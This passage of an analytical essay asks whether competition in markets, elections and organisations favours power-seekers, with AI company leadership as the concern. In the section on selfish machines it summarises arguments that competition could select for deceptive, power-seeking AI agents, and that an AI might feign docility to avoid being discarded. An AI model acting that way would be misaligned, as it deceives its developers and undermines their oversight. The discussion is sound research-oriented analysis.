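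Huber and colleagues asked teams of researchers to design their own online experiments on the question and ran 45 of them, with 18,123 participants. They randomly assigned each participant to the competitive or non-competitive version of one design. One design measured how much people exaggerated their scores on puzzles. Participants earned £0.10 for each correct answer they claimed, and in the competitive version they also got £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. Other designs measured donations to charity or generosity to other players.

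Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. When Huber and colleagues analysed all the designs in the same way, the effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the non-competitive groups would behave better than a random person from the competitive groups about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

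The results also varied far more between designs than chance would explain, so one could find a single experiment to support almost any view of how competition affects morals. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

Strangers playing online for a few pounds are a poor guide to someone running a large AI company. The experiments also measured how competition affects a typical participant, not which participants it rewards. Competition can have little effect on average behaviour and still strongly favour some participants over others. Suppose that 10% of the players in a puzzle game cheat, whether or not they are competing, and that a cheat always beats an honest opponent. If players are paired at random, cheats make up 19%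 of the winners, even though competition hasn't made anyone less honest. If those winners are then paired at random, cheats make up 34% of the next set of winners.

### Selfish machines and the people who choose them

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will select for selfishness in AI systems themselves. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, since they vary and developers copy the ones that do best. He expects companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral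 constraints".

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Evolution in the wild tends to produce selfish animals because nobody chooses which ones breed. People do choose which AI systems to develop, copy and release, which makes AI more like a domesticated species than a wild one.

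Boudry and Friederich deny that commercial competition must make AI less safe. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. They also agree that Hendrycks would be right about systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

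An AI that already had selfish aims might pretend to be docile so that developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness Hendrycks was trying to explain. Their reply succeeds against his evolutionary argument but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule out deception that arises in some other way.

If AI systems are like domesticated animals, their character depends on what their breeders want. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have also bred dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality. A power-seeking operator might select for systems that obey one person and have no scruples about anyone else. Domestication does not protect against that operator, and it makes who does the selecting more important.

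The process that selects the people who run AI companies is only partly deliberate. Investors and directors try to judge the founder, while customers mostly look at the product. Customers' attention to the product helped in aviation because passengers were the ones who would die in a crash. But an operator who seizes power may harm people who were never its customers, and its customers may get excellent service until the day it happens. Fines, lawsuits and regulation can partly address this by making it expensive to harm outsiders, so that more kinds of power-seeking lose money and Becker's argument applies to them.

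If, as Hendrycks argues, companies that leave more decisions to AI beat companies that leave fewer, bosses who insist on approving everything will tend to lose. That would put some power-seekers at a disadvantage but favour those who are happy to give orders to a large AI workforce that never objects, at least while the AI agents keep following orders.

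## Do contests for office favour those who want power most?

A firm can succeed or fail in a market without anyone judging the character of the person who runs it. Voters, party leaders or directors, by contrast, fill an office by choosing a particular person, and they may well prefer someone decent. But they can choose only among people who come forward, and the candidates decide how hard to compete. If people who want power over others compete hardest, they may win more often than those choosing would like.

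### Hayek on why the worst get on top

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that a totalitarian system would sooner or later put thugs in charge, whoever founded it. He was replying to the many people who thought that the Nazi regime was brutal because thugs happened to have founded it, and that decent people could run a similar system for everyone's benefit.

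Hayek starts with a public that has lost patience with slow parliaments and wants someone strong enough to get things done. To impose one plan on a whole country, a leader needs a large, disciplined group that agrees about nearly everything. Hayek gives three reasons why a society's worst people are more likely than its best to form that group. First, educated people tend to disagree about values, so the largest like-minded group will have low moral and intellectual standards. Second, the leader can enlarge the group with people who have no strong convictions and will accept a creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. Third, people find it easier to agree on hating an enemy than on any constructive task, so the leader will give them an enemy.

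Hayek has one argument about who follows a totalitarian leader and another about who gets the senior posts. The second is that a totalitarian state needs people to spy, deceive and intimidate, which people with moral convictions are reluctant to do. As a result, "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Hayek also thinks these posts satisfy only a taste for power and for being obeyed, so people with other tastes have little reason to want them.

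Hayek offers examples from Germany, Italy and Russia rather than systematic data, and he calls his point about educated people only "probably true". His argument about the posts needs less evidence. It assumes only that some people mind doing cruel things more than others do, so if promotion requires cruelty, those who mind will drop out.

He also limits the claim to collectivist and totalitarian systems. In the full chapter, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), he writes that nobody in a competitive society has even a fraction of the power that a socialist planning board would have, and that a private employer's power can be coercive but never extends over a person's whole life. Some later writers drop this restriction. For example, an article from the Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes free markets, credits Hayek with the claim that the worst get on top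 "in politics".

Hayek's chapter therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI company with many competitors will promote ruthless people, unless the job requires cruelty or deceit. It applies more to a company or government with a decisive lead, because the safety Hayek saw in private business came from having many separate owners.

### Office as a prize

In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) extend the worry to constitutional democracies by comparing political office to a monopoly sold at auction. The highest bidder for the monopoly is likely to be whoever plans to exploit it most fully, because that person expects the largest profit. In the same way, they argue, offices that give the holder discretion over other people attract those who value that discretion most. Many people may want to serve the public, but Brennan and Buchanan doubt that many want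 it strongly enough to beat someone who longs to rule.

They add that the winners will use office for personal projects, "be these moral or otherwise". A campaigner who has spent 20 years trying to abolish child labour may want office as badly as any would-be tyrant. So the argument implies that winners will want power intensely, but it doesn't imply that they will be power-seekers unless power-seekers want office even more than committed reformers do.

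Contests for office also differ from auctions because voters and directors can reject the keenest candidate, sometimes for seeming too keen, while an auctioneer sells to the highest bidder regardless of what the bidder intends. And candidates compete mostly through work, which some of them do much better than others.

Brennan and Buchanan wanted people who design constitutions to assume self-interest as a precaution, while accepting that this assumption can be more cynical than the evidence warrants. Their reason is that bad officeholders do more harm than good ones can make up for. In their example, half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the competitive price. The loss to society rises with the square of the cut in output. The average monopolist cuts output half as much as the greedy ones, so a calculation based on the average would put the loss at a quarter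 of what it would be if all were greedy. The actual loss is half, twice that estimate. Reports that the typical AI operator is well-meaning could similarly lead people to underestimate the harm that operators as a group could do.

### When ability offsets desire

A simple model of a contest shows how much an advantage in desire is worth. Two candidates compete for an office, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If candidate 1 puts in effort *x*₁ and candidate 2 puts in *x*₂, candidate 1 wins with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂). Let *V*₁ be what the office is worth to candidate 1 and *c*₁ what each unit of effort costs them. Candidate 1 then chooses *x*₁ to maximise:

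*V*₁ × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*₁*x*₁

It pays to work harder until the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the office, only just covers the cost. For candidate 1 that happens when *V*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₁, and for candidate 2 when *V*₂*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*₂. Dividing one equation by the other gives:

odds that candidate 1 wins = *x*₁/*x*₂ = (*V*₁/*c*₁)/(*V*₂/*c*₂)

Suppose a power-seeker values the office three times as much as an ordinary rival does, but is less able and must work twice as hard for the same result. The power-seeker's odds of winning are then 3 to 2, a 60% chance. As the table shows, the two have equal chances only when the power-seeker's handicap is as large as their extra desire for the office.

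| Cost of effort to the power-seeker, compared with the rival | Chance of winning if they value the office 3 times as much | Chance of winning if they value it 6 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 75% | 86% |
| Twice as high | 60% | 75% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 67% |
| Six times as high | 33% | 50% |

How hard it is for a candidate to compete depends on trust as well as skill. A candidate whom voters or directors distrust has to work harder for every supporter, so campaigning is harder for power-seekers when the choosers can recognise them. A power-seeker willing to lie may find campaigning easier than an honest rival does. The more luck matters, the closer the odds are to even. If the odds depended on the square root of the ratio of efforts, for example, the power-seeker in the 60% case would win 55% of the time.

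The advantage of a 60% chance of winning can compound over a career. If 5% of candidates are power-seekers and everyone competes in randomly matched pairs, five rounds at these odds would raise their share of the remaining candidates to about 12%.

The contest can also discourage decent people from entering. Say the office is worth 1 to the ordinary candidate and 3 to the power-seeker. After subtracting the effort of competing, the ordinary candidate can expect to gain 0.16 and the power-seeker 1.08. If entering also means losing 0.2, perhaps in privacy, the ordinary candidate will stay out and the power-seeker will win unopposed. Against another ordinary candidate, they would have expected to gain 0.25 and would have run.

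Brennan and Buchanan describe another way a few selfish people can spoil a contest. They imagine a mildly altruistic person who values a dollar for a stranger as much as ten cents for themselves. In one example, this person cooperates only if about 90% of the people they deal with are likely to cooperate too, and otherwise acts selfishly in self-defence. Honest candidates who expect a ruthless opponent might likewise copy that opponent's methods, making it harder for voters to tell them apart.

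### What elected politicians are like

Few studies measure how much politicians want power. *Who Wants To Be a Politician?* comes close. It uses surveys to compare the values of 106 British members of Parliament and 134 unsuccessful candidates with those of the public. The members cared more than the public about what psychologists call self-transcendence, roughly the welfare of other people and the world. But the importance people gave to power seemed to predict standing for Parliament as strongly as self-transcendence did. That fits Brennan and Buchanan's claim about who comes forward, though someone can value power highly and never consider taking it unlawfully.

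There is much more evidence about ability. Several economic models predict that politics will attract less able people, because able people have better careers to give up. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, tested this with records of more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal councils or the national parliament in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had scores from military enlistment tests, which most had taken at 18. One score came from a written reasoning test, and the other from an interview in which a psychologist rated the man's leadership potential, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

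Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man on both measures. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical mayor did better than about three-quarters of men. Mayors matched the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, who earned much more. Average scores rose with rank, from losing candidates to councillors to mayors. Family advantage explains only part of this, since elected politicians also outscored their siblings. Their lead over their siblings in leadership scores was 78% as large as their lead over the population.

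So a democratic contest can select strongly for ability. That keeps out power-seekers only if they are less able than their rivals, and the Swedish data cannot show whether they are. A psychologist interviewing candidates for emotional stability might mark down an impulsive bully but rate a calm manipulator very highly.

Competition between parties seems to lead them to choose better candidates. Galasso and Nannicini (*Competing on Good Politicians*, 2011) studied Italian members of parliament elected in single-member districts between 1994 and 2006, when national party leaders largely decided who stood where. In their model, a party can field experts, who appeal to voters without a firm party loyalty but are harder to recruit, or loyalists, who are useful mainly to the party. The model implies that the party should send its experts to the districts it might lose.

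The data fit this prediction. Galasso and Nannicini counted a district as safe if the previous winner had won by more than ten percentage points. New members from close districts had earned an average of €113,000 in the year before their election, compared with €83,000 for those from safe ones. Former party officials made up 5% of members from close districts and 9% from safe ones. Members from close districts missed 23% of electronic votes without a legitimate reason, while those from safe districts missed 36%.

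Members in close districts might attend more only because they fear losing their seats. To separate this effect from selection, Galasso and Nannicini used the breakup of national alliances between elections, which suddenly made some districts closer or safer. Attendance still depended heavily on how close the district had been when the party picked its candidate, so selection explained most of the difference. Fear of losing also mattered, especially for less qualified members, who worked harder once their safe districts became competitive.

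Both effects are encouraging about members' competence and diligence, but neither shows what the members wanted power for. A party leader who needs to win a close district looks for a candidate its voters will like. If those voters like domineering candidates, competition gives the leader a reason to pick one.

### Cheats and government jobs

Character is easier to study in people who have not yet started their careers. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) asked whether dishonest students in India were especially likely to want government jobs. According to an earlier draft, they had 669 final-year students in Bangalore each roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a very high total was unlikely to be luck. About a third reported totals that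 an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time.

Students who reported above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. That difference is only weakly significant, but the result is firmer across the whole range of scores, where each additional standard deviation of points went with a rise of 4.2 percentage points in that likelihood. Students who kept more money for themselves rather than giving it to charity also tended to prefer government jobs.

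To test whether cheating for small sums in a dice game predicts corruption at work, Hanna and Wang also gave the game to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had checked the nurses' attendance in surprise visits, and nurses who reported above-median totals were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to be absent from work. India fills many government posts by competitive examination, but the students' scores on tests of memory and reasoning were unrelated to their cheating. Choosing the ablest applicants would therefore not have changed the share of cheats.

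Denmark shows the opposite pattern. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, gave a similar test in a country that regularly ranks among the least corrupt in the world. In the 2018 version of their paper, Barfort and colleagues report on 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. The students guessed the result of a die roll 40 times and won money for each correct guess, but they reported their guesses only after seeing the result. An honest person would be right about one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

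cheating rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses out of 40 has an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for other students.

Pay seems to explain part of the difference. The Danish state pays less than private employers, and the students who cared most about pay were less honest and less interested in public service. Simple measures of generosity and interest in pay accounted for about 30% of the link between honesty and career choice. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students.

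India and Denmark differ in too many ways for two studies to prove what causes the contrast. Still, the contrast fits the contest model, since an office that offers bribes or easy absences is worth more to cheats, and one that offers modest pay and little chance to steal is worth less to them. Both studies record which jobs students wanted, not who got them, and someone who cheats for pocket money may have no interest in ruling anybody. Low pay could deter greedy people from public office without deterring those who want power.

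### When a ruler does the choosing

When filling senior posts, dictators generally prefer loyal candidates to competent ones, because a competent subordinate is better able to see when the dictator is weak and change sides. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in a paper on dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers, and Sonin explains it in The Moscow Times column *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013).

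Suppose one plot in five would succeed if the chief minister joined it. A minister who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones would have a 20% chance of success, and will probably stay loyal if failure means execution. One who can tell the difference will join only the plots that will succeed. The ruler is therefore safer with the duller minister, even though the country is worse run. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off. He and two colleagues are working on a version in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to take the top job.

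A ruler who appoints people this way keeps out the able and ambitious power-seekers who might replace him. But this protects the ruler, who may be a power-seeker too, and leaves fewer people around him with the skill to remove him.

Lower down the hierarchy, a ruler may find willing staff among people who do not particularly want power. Suppose an army discharges officers who miss promotion, and the secret police will take anyone prepared to do its work. An officer with a poor record may dislike interrogating prisoners but volunteer to avoid losing a job. A colleague with good prospects has no such reason to volunteer.

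In this imagined army, as in Hayek's account, being willing to do bad things leads to promotion. Hayek thought that such posts appealed to a taste for power, but here the motive is ordinary worry about a career. If that can be enough, keeping power-seekers out of junior posts would not necessarily leave a dictator short of willing staff.

The head of an AI company may also prefer deputies who pose no threat, but mediocre researchers would badly hurt the company if its competitors hired better ones. Able employees therefore have some influence over their boss, at least until AI systems can do their work.

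### Which of these conditions AI companies share

Italian parties chose better-qualified candidates in districts where a poor choice could lose them the seat. Directors and investors in AI companies have a similar reason to choose a competent chief executive, since a bad one can lose them a great deal of money. They have less reason to look for restraint, because a seizure of power would mostly harm outsiders, and shareholders might profit for a while.

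Swedish parties get to observe many of their parliamentary candidates in lesser offices first. Of the members elected to Sweden's parliament in 2010, 72% had also won a council seat for the same party at some point since 1982, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. Some AI leaders have risen in a similar way. Sundar Pichai spent years in other jobs at Google before he became its chief executive. But Sam Altman and Dario Amodei lead companies that they helped to found. Investors and employees had to back them, but nobody promoted them to the top of an existing organisation after watching them run smaller parts of it. Founders skip a stage at which colleagues might have blocked them, though this is not evidence about either man's character.

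The Danish civil service attracts honest students partly because it pays modestly. Leading AI companies pay very well, and they give whoever runs them influence over a powerful technology. As AI becomes more capable, the value of that influence will probably grow fastest for people who want to control others. In the contest model, if the power-seeker valued the post six times as much as the rival instead of three times, and effort were still twice as burdensome for them as for the rival, their chance of winning would rise from 60% to 75%.

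Brennan and Buchanan propose rules that limit what officeholders can do. Such rules can also change who wants to win. If they removed everything the power-seeker hoped to gain beyond what the ordinary candidate would get, the two would value the post equally. The power-seeker, who still finds effort twice as burdensome, would then win only a third of the time. This works only if the power-seeker believes the rules will still bind the winner. A candidate who expects to control the board, or to have AI that no regulator can keep up with, would see the limits as temporary and fight as hard as before.

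## Do selfish and manipulative people rise in organisations?

Psychologists have come closest to measuring whether power-seekers' stronger desire for office outweighs their handicaps. They test people's personalities and compare the results with how far those people advance at work. The tests cover dark traits and disagreeableness, which are only stand-ins for an intention to seize power.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. They use "malevolent" only for people who clearly have at least some dark traits to a very high degree. Their main examples are dictators, including Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They add, more tentatively, that malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because such people often crave power and fame, and some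 of their traits may help them gain power.

The dictators show that malevolent people can reach the top, but not that they get there more often than others. To establish that, we would need to know how many malevolent people and how many decent people tried and failed. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They point out that anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a considerable disadvantage when a country is unstable and lawless, but few business careers involve such conditions.

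*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 3,387 people. Those with more psychopathic traits had held slightly more leadership positions, with a correlation of 0.13. If both measures followed bell curves, the more psychopathic of two random people would have held more positions about 54% of the time. Boldness had a stronger link to leadership (0.15) than coldheartedness did (0.05). The survey measured traits and positions at the same time, so it cannot show whether the traits came first.

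### Students followed for 14 years

A better test would measure personality before anyone has power, then see years later who gained it. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this twice in *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, registering their analysis plans in advance. They used personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in for course credit. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, they asked the former students about their jobs.

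The first study had 457 participants, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second had 214 different participants, and 540 colleagues also rated the participants' influence and behaviour. The colleagues' ratings agreed well with the participants' own reports.

Disagreeable students did not end up with more power than agreeable ones. Participants who were one standard deviation more disagreeable had, on average, 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.020 in the second, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. For extraversion, the figures were about 0.25 and 0.24. The more extraverted of two random participants would have more power about 58% of the time, and the more disagreeable about 51%. Moderately disagreeable people did not have more power than those who were very disagreeable or not disagreeable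 at all. The result did not clearly differ between men and women, large and small organisations, or harsh and friendly workplaces.

To find out why, Anderson and colleagues used the second study to compare four kinds of workplace behaviour. The table shows how each correlated with participants' power and with their personality as students.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Extraversion | Disagreeableness |
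|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating people | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Generous, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Extraverts showed more of every behaviour linked to power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was linked to having more power, but they were also less generous, which was linked to having less. When Anderson and colleagues analysed both paths together, aggression added 0.114 to disagreeable people's power and lack of generosity took away 0.156, so the two roughly cancelled out. This explanation is less secure than the main result because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. Some people may become intimidating only after they get power,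 which Anderson and colleagues suggest is why so many bosses seem nasty even though nastiness did not help them get the job.

Researchers have concluded that organisations give power to disagreeable people at the same rate as to agreeable ones. This contradicts the idea that disagreeable people have an advantage, but it also weakens the hopeful argument that competition filters out power-seekers, which depends on organisations holding disagreeable people back.

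Only 32.5% of the people whom Anderson and colleagues reached by email completed the first study's follow-up survey. Participants and non-participants had similar personalities, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias. The study could still have missed a link between disagreeableness and power if disagreeable executives were too busy to reply but disagreeable people in junior jobs were not.

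### Looking like a leader

Narcissists might do better than other disagreeable people because they often make a good first impression. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined earlier studies to compare how narcissism relates to emergence (becoming a leader or being seen as one) and to effectiveness (doing the job well).

Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism correlated at 0.16 with emerging as a leader, after a correction for measurement error. At that strength, the more narcissistic of two people would look more like a leader about 55% of the time. Most of the samples were of undergraduates, often in group discussions with no appointed leader. The correlation was 0.17 for undergraduates and 0.12 for working adults. In one of the three studies in *Leader emergence* (Brunell and colleagues, 2008), trained experts watched executives in such discussions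 and also tended to rate the narcissists as leaders.

Extraversion seems to explain the whole correlation between narcissism and emergence as a leader. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with emergence at 0.33. If narcissists stood out only because they were extraverted, we would expect narcissism to correlate with emergence at about 0.18 (0.55 × 0.33), slightly more than the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found. So people who don't admire vanity can still end up with vain leaders if they prefer outgoing candidates, who are more likely to be narcissists.

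The good impression narcissists make may not last. Grijalva and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus in which groups met for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile and arrogant. In the combined data, the correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when the people rating someone had known them for less than a week, and 0.09 when they had known them for longer. The gap could be due to chance, since the second group had only 848 people. If it is real, narcissists have less of an advantage in long careers among the same colleagues than where people make quick decisions about strangers.

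*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), the largest review of psychopathy and leadership, combined 92 samples. It found that psychopathy had a weak positive correlation with emerging as a leader and a weak negative one with being effective as a leader. The negative correlation was moderate for transformational leadership, which roughly means inspiring and developing one's staff. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

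The averages combine men and women, whose results differ. Among men, psychopathic tendencies had weak positive correlations with both leadership emergence and effectiveness. Among women, they had almost no link with emergence and a negative one with effectiveness. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms describe this as a double standard in which men are rewarded for behaviour that women are punished for. They also say that organisations completely fail to screen out psychopathic tendencies when choosing male leaders. Men run most of the best-known AI companies, so the figures for men are probably the better guide here.

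Even a weak link between these traits and leadership can reflect a real advantage in getting appointed. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to how their peers rated them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at impressing whoever makes appointments than at winning over their colleagues.

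### Whether the job exposes them

Even if narcissists and psychopaths get promoted slightly more often at first, they might fall behind later if they do their jobs badly. There is little evidence that narcissists do their jobs badly. In the 32 samples that Grijalva and colleagues combined, narcissism correlated at 0.03 with leaders' effectiveness, which is not reliably different from zero. The correlation was 0.29 when leaders rated themselves, but only 0.04 when supervisors rated them and 0.02 when peers did. Moderately narcissistic leaders also did better than those with very high or very low scores, a pattern the average correlation doesn't show. If that pattern holds, performance reviews would weed out extreme narcissists along with unusually modest people.

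O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) examined job performance in general rather than leadership, and found correlations of −0.07 for Machiavellianism, −0.03 for narcissism and −0.10 for psychopathy. Together, the three traits explained about 1% of the variation in performance. A company that promoted strictly on performance would therefore have screened out few people with these traits.

Roth and Klehe (2025) found a larger effect for psychopathy in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*. They combined 166 samples totalling 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially reduces task performance and willingness to help the organisation beyond one's formal duties. It was also associated with more harmful behaviour, such as bullying and sabotage. Their review is probably the better guide because it is newer and larger. It gives the hopeful argument some support, since an employer who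 can measure what people do and acts on it should promote fewer psychopaths.

Psychologists, however, distinguish secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive, hostile and easily upset, from primary psychopathy, which is cold, fearless and calculating. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* that the damage to job performance came mostly from the secondary kind. Lilienfeld and colleagues found a similar split in income, with people who scored higher on a scale of self-centred impulsiveness earning less (−0.15) and bold people earning slightly more (0.06). Competition on performance may thus remove people who lose their tempers but leave patient manipulators, who would be more capable of planning a seizure of power.

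Hedge funds offer an unusually direct test because returns measure a manager's performance. Leanne ten Brinke and two colleagues rated 101 hedge fund managers for dark traits, such as psychopathy and narcissism, from videos of interviews, and compared the ratings with their funds' returns. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2018), they report that managers who seemed more psychopathic earned lower returns, and that more narcissistic managers earned less for the risks they took. This counts against the idea that ruthlessness makes people good at finance. But all 101 had already persuaded investors to trust them with money. If skill and ruthlessness both help people do that, the two can look opposed among fund managers even if they are unrelated in the wider population. The managers also kept running their funds, which suggests that poor returns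 do not remove such people quickly.

Intelligence does not separate people with dark traits from others either. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues found no consistent link between general mental ability and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy in a different meta-analysis, which covered 48 samples. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a review of 143 studies, reached almost the same conclusion, except that impulsive psychopaths were slightly less intelligent than average. A company that hires only very clever people will therefore end up with about as many narcissists and manipulators as one that does not.

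Subordinates may see problems that results don't reveal. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* combined 24 samples and found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership. The true correlation is probably lower, because the link was strongest when the same subordinates rated both the leader's narcissism and their leadership, and people who dislike a boss tend to rate them badly on everything. Even so, a board that hears mostly from the chief executive and the accountants will miss what subordinates know.

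### Promoting whoever gets the best result

Judging candidates by results can favour reckless people even when recklessness loses money. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models managers who compete to become chief executive. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they take more of it, and some get spectacular results by luck. This makes an overconfident manager more likely than a realistic one to win the promotion.

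Suppose a company has ten managers, two of them overconfident. The eight realistic managers each earn the company £5 million a year. Each overconfident manager has a 25% chance of earning it £16 million and otherwise earns it nothing, which averages £4 million. If the company promotes whoever had the best year, an overconfident manager will get the job 44% of the time, although they make up only 20% of the candidates and earn the company less on average. If there are 50 managers, ten of them overconfident, an overconfident manager will get the job 94% of the time.

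A longer record helps less than one might expect. If the company of ten compares total earnings over 20 years, an overconfident manager still wins 38% of the time. The company would do better to examine how managers made their decisions, including what they knew about the risks.

Goel and Thakor argue that a moderately overconfident chief executive can raise a firm's value, because most managers are too cautious from the shareholders' point of view. A board might therefore choose such a person deliberately. Overconfidence is different from wanting to control others, but Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link overconfidence to narcissism and Machiavellianism. If that link is strong enough, promoting whoever gets the best results will raise the share of people with those traits at the top, even if nobody prefers them.

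Drawing lots would remove this bias. Althaus and Baumann note that rulers chosen at random or by inheritance are as likely to be malevolent as the general population, which may be better than a fierce contest if it favours ruthless people. They add that a good selection procedure could do better than chance. In the company of ten, choosing anyone at random would promote an overconfident manager 20% of the time. Drawing lots among the five best performers would lower this to 10%, because the overconfident managers who failed would not make the shortlist and the lucky ones would share it with realistic colleagues.

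Choosing leaders partly by chance may also affect how they behave in the job. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Joël Berger and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which overconfident people showed less hubris as leaders if they were chosen by lot from a preselected group than if they had simply won a competition. Someone who knows that luck helped them has less reason to feel entitled to power. A laboratory group is very different from a trillion-dollar company, whose shareholders would probably object to a lottery. But a board could still treat the top few candidates as roughly equal and choose among them on grounds other than their latest results.

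### People whom these studies miss

The participants in Anderson and colleagues' studies were about 38 years old on average, and few can have been running large companies. A small effect among ordinary employees could matter much more at the very top. In the first study, the plausible range for the effect of disagreeableness on power ran from −0.04 to 0.14. If disagreeableness and power both follow bell curves and the relationship between them is the same at every level, the most disagreeable 5% of the population would make up about 4% of the most powerful one in 10,000 people at the bottom of that range, 7% at the study's best estimate and 14% at the top of the range. These shares give filter ratios from about 0.7 to 3, so the study is compatible with anything from a mild filter against disagreeable people to a fairly strong one in their favour.

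Founders are another gap in the evidence. Anderson and colleagues' first study left out people who worked for themselves or in organisations with fewer than five staff, as many new companies are. A founder whose company grows can lead a large organisation without ever being promoted. Investors do most of the choosing among founders, and they may decide after a handful of meetings. This is closer to a discussion among strangers, where narcissists do best, than to a 14-year career among colleagues who share their impressions. The resemblance is loose, because investors also check references and study the business.

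The studies may also misclassify the most capable manipulators. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous malevolent people control their impulses, understand how others see them and work hard to hide their malevolence. Such people seldom see a therapist or go to prison, where researchers have recruited many of the psychopaths they study. A clever manipulator can also lie on a questionnaire. The students Anderson and colleagues studied had little reason to lie, since no job depended on their answers, but those who habitually pretend to be someone else may have done so anyway.

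If personality tests miss skilful manipulators, studies could underestimate how often manipulators rise. Suppose that 20% of ordinary managers reach senior posts, and that 60 out of 100 manipulators are clumsy and 40 are skilful. If 10% of the clumsy ones and 35% of the skilful ones reach senior posts, that makes 6 and 14 people, or 20 out of 100, the same rate as ordinary managers. But if the test classes the skilful ones as ordinary, researchers will count only the clumsy ones as manipulators and conclude that manipulators are about half as likely to rise.

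Close contact does not necessarily expose selfish and manipulative people. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill as saying that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Both men may have had diplomatic reasons for saying they trusted Stalin, but they also had better information about him than most boards have about a candidate.

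AI could change the balance that Anderson and colleagues found. Their participants needed colleagues, and lost about as much power by being ungenerous as they gained by being aggressive. The researchers ask whether disagreeableness might help in organisations where relationships matter little. A chief executive who relies mainly on AI systems to do the work has fewer colleagues to alienate, but can still intimidate directors, officials and rivals. If the penalty for being ungenerous fell by half and the benefit of aggression stayed the same, the net effect of disagreeableness on power would go from about −0.04 to +0.04. With no penalty, it would be 0.11, nearly half the advantage that extraverts had.

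## Are power-seekers held back by lack of skill or of supporters?

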